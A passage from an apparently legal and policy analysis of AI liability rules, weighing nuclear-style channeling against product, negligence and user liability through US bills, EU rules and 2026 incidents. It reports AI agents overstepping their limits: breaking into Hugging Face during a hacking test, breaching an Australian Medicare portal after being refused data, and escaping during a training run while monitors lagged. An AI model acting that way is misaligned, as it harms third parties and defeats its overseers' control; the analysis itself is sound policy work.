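Congress could also shield developers by limiting what states may do. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal AI legislation that proposes limiting state penalties against developers for other people's unlawful conduct involving their models. The law firm Proskauer (2026) compares the purpose of this limit to that of Section 230, which protects websites. If a criminal used a model to build a computer worm, the limit could protect the developer even if it had released the model without reasonable safeguards. Whether the limit also blocked victims' claims for damages would depend on Congress's wording.

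The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is much narrower. It would bar states from placing new obligations on frontier developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the bill would preserve generally applicable law and state rules for deployers and users. Negligence suits against developers would therefore survive. A strict liability law like the ARCH Act probably would too, because liability is not one of the three areas, though a developer might argue that such a law is a new obligation.

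Trahan has since moved further towards preserving state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that, according to her November summary, a revised version would let states keep any rules stronger than the federal ones. She had not released the full text. Stan reported in September that the Senate draft that would override state AI laws would also impose a federal duty of care on AI companies. That duty would help victims only if they could sue over a breach.

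In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing a proposed three-year federal freeze on state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes their warning that the industry would "weaponize" such a clause in court. Their concern applies to liability too, since a company facing a large claim would have good reason to argue that a vague federal clause blocks the claim.

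### The AI LEAD Act, with deployers in reserve

The *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) takes the opposite approach to the RISE Act. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous. Liability for such a defect would be strict, so a developer could be liable even if it had taken every possible precaution.

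Victims who claim that a model's design was careless would usually have to show that the developer could have adopted a safer one. That could be very hard with a frontier model, because a safer design may not exist yet. The bill doesn't make clear whether the same requirement applies to the strict liability claim. If it does, strict liability would help victims much less than it appears to.

Deployers would be liable as developers if they substantially modified the system in a way the developer had not expected, or intentionally misused it. Otherwise a court would have to dismiss them from the case, provided the developer was a party and could pay the likely judgment. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable for everything the developer would have owed, a position similar to that of suppliers under Austria's nuclear law. The deployer could then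 seek reimbursement from the developer, but a claim against an insolvent company is usually worth little.

The reserve works only if the deployer has money. A national bank could pay a substantial share of a large loss, but the software company in the grid example could add only $50 million. That company might not qualify for dismissal anyway, because it coded the agent and the bill defines a developer as anyone who designs or codes an AI system.

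The test for misuse is also narrow because it requires intent. A deployer that carelessly skipped a safety check would not be liable under the federal claim. State negligence law would still apply, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. The bill doesn't mention chip makers, cloud providers or data suppliers, so they too would mostly remain under state law.

The Senate Judiciary Committee lists the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center among the bill's supporters. Both have an interest in more lawsuits. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Durbin argues that the threat of suits would make companies design safer products. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that the bill would apply to harm from before it became law, which could raise concerns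 about fairness and due process.

In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* listed no progress on the bill since its introduction. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of a wider federal AI law contains a title whose headings closely match the bill's, but Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes that draft as unlikely to advance in its current form. All these federal bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. That probably improves the prospects of a bill like the AI LEAD Act, although Durbin is retiring.

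### One party, every party or the user

Victims need not find it much harder to sue when several parties are liable than when only one is. The dispenser patients could claim full damages from the German company and leave it to argue with the developer over who bears the loss. Exclusive liability would mainly spare the companies that argument. The EU's relaxed standard of proof helps the patients most, and a legislature could combine it with any choice of defendant. Making the user liable gives a patient an obvious defendant, her doctor, but she must prove that the doctor was careless, and the companies that know how the model works are no longer in the case.

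Exclusive liability has its greatest advantage in insurance. Under the EU rules, the dispenser maker and the developer both need cover for the same failure, and thousands of other companies might build products on the same model.

User liability has a similar but less obvious problem. Suppose a flaw in a diagnostic model injures two patients at each of 500 clinics, and each patient loses $1 million. If every clinic was careless, each would owe $2 million, which its malpractice insurance might well cover. The patients would then be paid, but insurers that had treated the clinics as 500 separate risks would owe $1 billion for one flaw. They would probably then exclude AI errors from malpractice policies, and clinics would have to pay for later errors themselves.

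That example is still the best case for user liability, because each of many defendants is liable for only a small part of the harm. When one deployer causes $10 billion of damage, nobody else shares the liability. The RISE Act is therefore easier to defend for everyday professional errors than SB 3444 is for catastrophes, where the remaining defendants may be a small company and a criminal.

Making users liable puts some indirect pressure on developers. Doctors who must pay for a tool's mistakes will avoid tools that make many, and the documents required by the RISE Act would help them choose. But a doctor can't learn from experience about a failure that happens once in twenty years. Exclusive liability has the opposite weakness, because the developer has to use contracts and inspections to make deployers careful.

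The EU rules put direct pressure on both the developer and the company that builds its model into a product, though the development-risk defense and contractual limits on recourse weaken that pressure. The rules put almost no pressure on chip makers or data suppliers. A hospital that only uses a defective product falls outside the directive, so its incentive to take care comes only from national law.

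The main uncertainty about the EU approach is whether so many potentially liable companies will be able to get affordable insurance. The directive requires the Commission to report on the availability of product liability insurance by 9 December 2030.

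## The AI incidents of 2026 and the question of who the operator is

A law that makes one party liable needs a reliable way to identify that party. Nuclear law identifies the operator by its license, but no government licenses companies to run AI models. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems several times while their developers were testing or training them. These incidents are the best cases so far for judging whether a model has an operator in the nuclear sense.

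### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 it detected and shut out an intruder in its systems, days before anyone connected the attack with OpenAI. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a group of its own agents.

OpenAI had trained the models and was running them in its own research environment to find the limits of their hacking ability. For this test it had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. As KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, put it, OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to break into another company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model used only internally was mainly responsible.

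Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

The known harm was modest. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests, and no other customer content. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done, but the $100 million was not an estimate of loss. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July.

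OpenAI was about as close to a nuclear operator as an AI company can be. It chose the task, lowered the safeguards, built the test environment and could end the test. Other companies contributed much less. OpenAI does not name a cloud host in its account. The nearest equivalent here to a pump maker that sold a part with a hidden defect is the software vendor to which OpenAI reported previously unknown flaws in its product.

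Under full exclusivity, Hugging Face could claim only from OpenAI and not from the host or the vendor. It would lose little, because OpenAI could easily pay for an accident of this size, and gain little, because OpenAI had already admitted that the agents were its own. Strict liability would help more, though Hugging Face would have good evidence of carelessness anyway. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's technical report, describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

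### Two lawsuits that Hugging Face did not bring

Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), sued the company in San Francisco instead. Lotz (2026) covered the case on 29 September in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

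LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law. According to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*, the group bases its right to sue on the staff time it diverted to informing regulators and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST's argument looks weaker, because informing people about dangerous technology is close to its ordinary work. OpenAI calls the suit "without merit".

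California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its testing is a public nuisance and that the company misled the public about its safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 of those incidents. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports.

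California wants a court to change OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the total would be only $400,000. The count can be much higher in cases about misleading the public, because courts may treat every misleading statement as a separate violation.

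Neither suit asks for compensation for Hugging Face. Nuclear channeling concerns compensation for damage, so a similar AI law would probably not affect either suit. Both suits also already target the developer, OpenAI. A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop the testing until it can show that the work is safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

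### The Australian government portal

On 19 June, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. One Australian agency's website refused it some data, so it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system run by Services Australia. It copied public and non-public files. The data were aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

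OpenAI trained the model and ran the agent, so it would again be the obvious operator. But the victim didn't know it had been attacked. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay in notification from documents tabled in Parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, in an email to an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first read it a day and a half later.

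Channeling would not have helped Services Australia during those 83 days. Radiation from a damaged reactor can be traced to a known site, but an intrusion can come from any model, or from a person. A rule that makes only the developer liable becomes useful once the victim knows whose agent it was.

Australia's response has focused on reporting and prevention. In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company's response had not been good enough. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), he said that real-time monitoring had since let OpenAI tell the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another intrusion, into a crime research database.

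In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a regulator that could penalize companies for slow reporting. The review also suggested a new criminal offense for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models' harmful conduct. As described, the offense would apply to a developer no matter who was running the model, but only if the developer had been careless. The police have not opened an investigation, and the prime minister called the direct effects minor.

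Full exclusivity would change almost nothing here, because Services Australia has no obvious defendant other than OpenAI. An Australian court would also have no reason to apply an American channeling law.

### When an outside firm sets up the test

After the Hugging Face attack, other developers disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' systems during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models did so in misconfigured tests going back to April, and that malicious software from one of them ran on 15 systems. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* mentions a similar disclosure by Google. A developer that misconfigures its own test is in the same position as OpenAI.

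Meta's case is harder because Meta blamed the setup of Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models for security risks. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI had already described incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

Full exclusivity would help the company that Meta's model entered. The company would claim from Meta and wouldn't need to find out whether Meta or Irregular made the mistake, which is hard for an outsider to do. Meta can also pay far more than Irregular, a startup that raised about $80 million in 2025.

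Irregular would owe the victim nothing, even if Meta was right about the setup. Meta could recover from Irregular only if their contract allowed it, and a small firm would be unlikely to promise to cover unlimited losses. Irregular would still have a considerable incentive to protect its reputation, since only a few developers buy this kind of testing and any of them could drop it. But that incentive works only if the developers learn what went wrong, and a tester that can't be sued has one less reason to tell them.

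Under ordinary law the victim could sue both companies. Strangers would find it hard to sue a tester over a bad report, but a tester that runs a model and lets it attack them has caused the harm much more directly. If the victim lost $5 million and a court put 60% of the fault on Irregular, the firm's share would be $3 million, which it could probably pay. That risk would give it a good reason to double-check the setup.

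A channeling law could treat the tester as the operator during the test, much as liability for spent nuclear fuel passes to the company that takes charge of it. That would put liability on whoever controls the setup, but would leave the victims of a serious accident with a claim against a startup. Keeping the developer liable to victims and giving it a right to recover from a careless tester would work better.

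If only the developer could be liable, it would also have to pay for mistakes made by government testers at the AI Security Institute. It might then refuse to give the institute versions of its models with the safeguards lowered, which are the most useful ones to test.

### Victims with weak security

Hugging Face's own investigation found two flaws in its software that had helped the intruders. Under California's negligence rules, a court reduces damages by the victim's share of the fault. If Hugging Face lost $10 million and a jury found it 20% at fault, it would recover $8 million. The Vienna Convention, which covers nuclear damage, lets a court reduce compensation only if national law allows it and the victim was grossly negligent or meant to cause the damage. Under that rule, Hugging Face would probably recover the full $10 million.

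That rule makes sense for someone who lives near a reactor and can do nothing to stop a meltdown, but companies can do a great deal to stop an intruder. Services Australia, for example, could have retired its old portal. Under an AI law that copied the nuclear rule, companies would recover their full losses from break-ins they could have prevented cheaply.

If the agents had copied customers' private files, exclusive channeling would have let the customers sue only OpenAI, even though Hugging Face had kept the files on flawed software. A hospital or bank that lost its customers' data would likewise be immune if the intruder was a frontier model, though it would be liable for the same breach by a person. As more attackers use AI agents, that immunity would cover more of the companies that hold other people's data. Most discussions of channeling consider chip makers and cloud providers, but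 companies that hold data are a much larger group, and their precautions probably matter more.

### Losses too small for a special regime

None of these incidents comes near the ARCH Act's thresholds. Even if each of the 80 incidents in California's complaint had cost $1 million, which is probably far too high, their total cost would be below Trout's $100 million threshold. According to KQED, the Hugging Face attack fell outside California's existing frontier AI law, which mainly requires a developer to report a loss of control if someone is killed or injured.

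Ordinary law therefore governs all of these incidents, and it still would if a legislature adopted channeling for catastrophes. Irregular could then be liable for its share of a $5 million break-in but immune after a $5 billion one, so the law would deter it least from the mistakes that could do the most harm. It would still need insurance for smaller accidents.

Trout's proposal might change this, because it also covers near misses. California argues that OpenAI's conduct put critical infrastructure at risk, and a court that agreed might treat the attack on Hugging Face as a near miss. But nobody can say how close a group of agents came to causing a disaster when it broke into a website to do better on a test. If Hugging Face's right to sue the software vendor depended on the answer, the parties would spend years arguing about it.

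### The same model in other hands

In the two OpenAI incidents, the same company trained the model, ran it and chose its task. Different parties hold these roles once a developer lets others use the model.

| Who runs the model | Who sets the task and limits | Who can see what it does | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, in its own test | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| An outside tester, on its own machines | Tester | Tester | Tester |
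| A customer, through the developer's service | Customer, within the developer's rules | Customer, and the developer in part | Either |
| A company that fine-tuned published weights | That company | That company | That company |
| Anyone with a copy of published weights | That person | That person | That person |

Suppose a security company uses a hosted OpenAI model to look for weaknesses in a client's network. The company forgets to restrict the agent to that network, and the agent breaks into a stranger's systems and does $10 million of damage. A court might put 70% of the fault on the security company and 30% on OpenAI for failing to notice. Under full exclusivity, OpenAI would pay the whole $10 million, even though the security company could have prevented the accident with an hour's work.

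Fine-tuning moves control further away from the developer. OpenAI lowered the safeguards on its own models in July, and another company could do the same to a published model by training it further. That company would know it had made the model more dangerous, while the original developer might not know the company existed. Full exclusivity would still make the original developer pay and leave the other company immune. The EU's product liability rules would not leave that company immune if it sold the modified model.

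Holding a developer liable for deciding to publish a model's weights, as the ARCH Act does, is easier to justify than calling the developer an operator of an unmodified copy. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. OpenAI could not have done this to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

A liability rule should take into account the benefits of published models. Hugging Face used open models to contain the attack and reconstruct what happened. Developers that had to pay for every misuse of their published models would probably publish fewer of them, and defenders would lose tools like these.

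### How much a developer controls through hosting

Supporters of channeling can reply that most frontier models are not published, and that a developer hosting its own model has much more control over it than a reactor maker has over a reactor it has sold.

There is some evidence for this. OpenAI (2026) concluded in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the agents' behavior as unsafe. Developers can also search records of conversations with their models, which chip makers cannot do. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the attack and found no similar intrusion into Australian sites.

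But OpenAI's conclusion comes from applying its safeguards to an attack it already knew about, and detecting an attack doesn't necessarily stop it. California's complaint describes an agent that escaped during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before a person stepped in. The Medicare breach was found almost two months later, in records of the company's own agents. Customers' use is probably harder to monitor, because the developer doesn't know what each customer is allowed to do. A request to break into a server looks much the same whether or not the customer owns the server.

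Cloud companies also host other companies' models and sell access to them. Amazon, for example, has told users of its Bedrock service that it does not share their prompts with the models' developers. In that arrangement, the cloud company is better placed than the developer to notice an attack and cut off the customer.

A developer therefore has partial control over a hosted model, much as a bank has partial control over its customers' accounts. A bank can see payments and freeze an account, and the law can reasonably penalize it for ignoring obvious fraud. But few people would hold the bank solely liable when a customer commits fraud.
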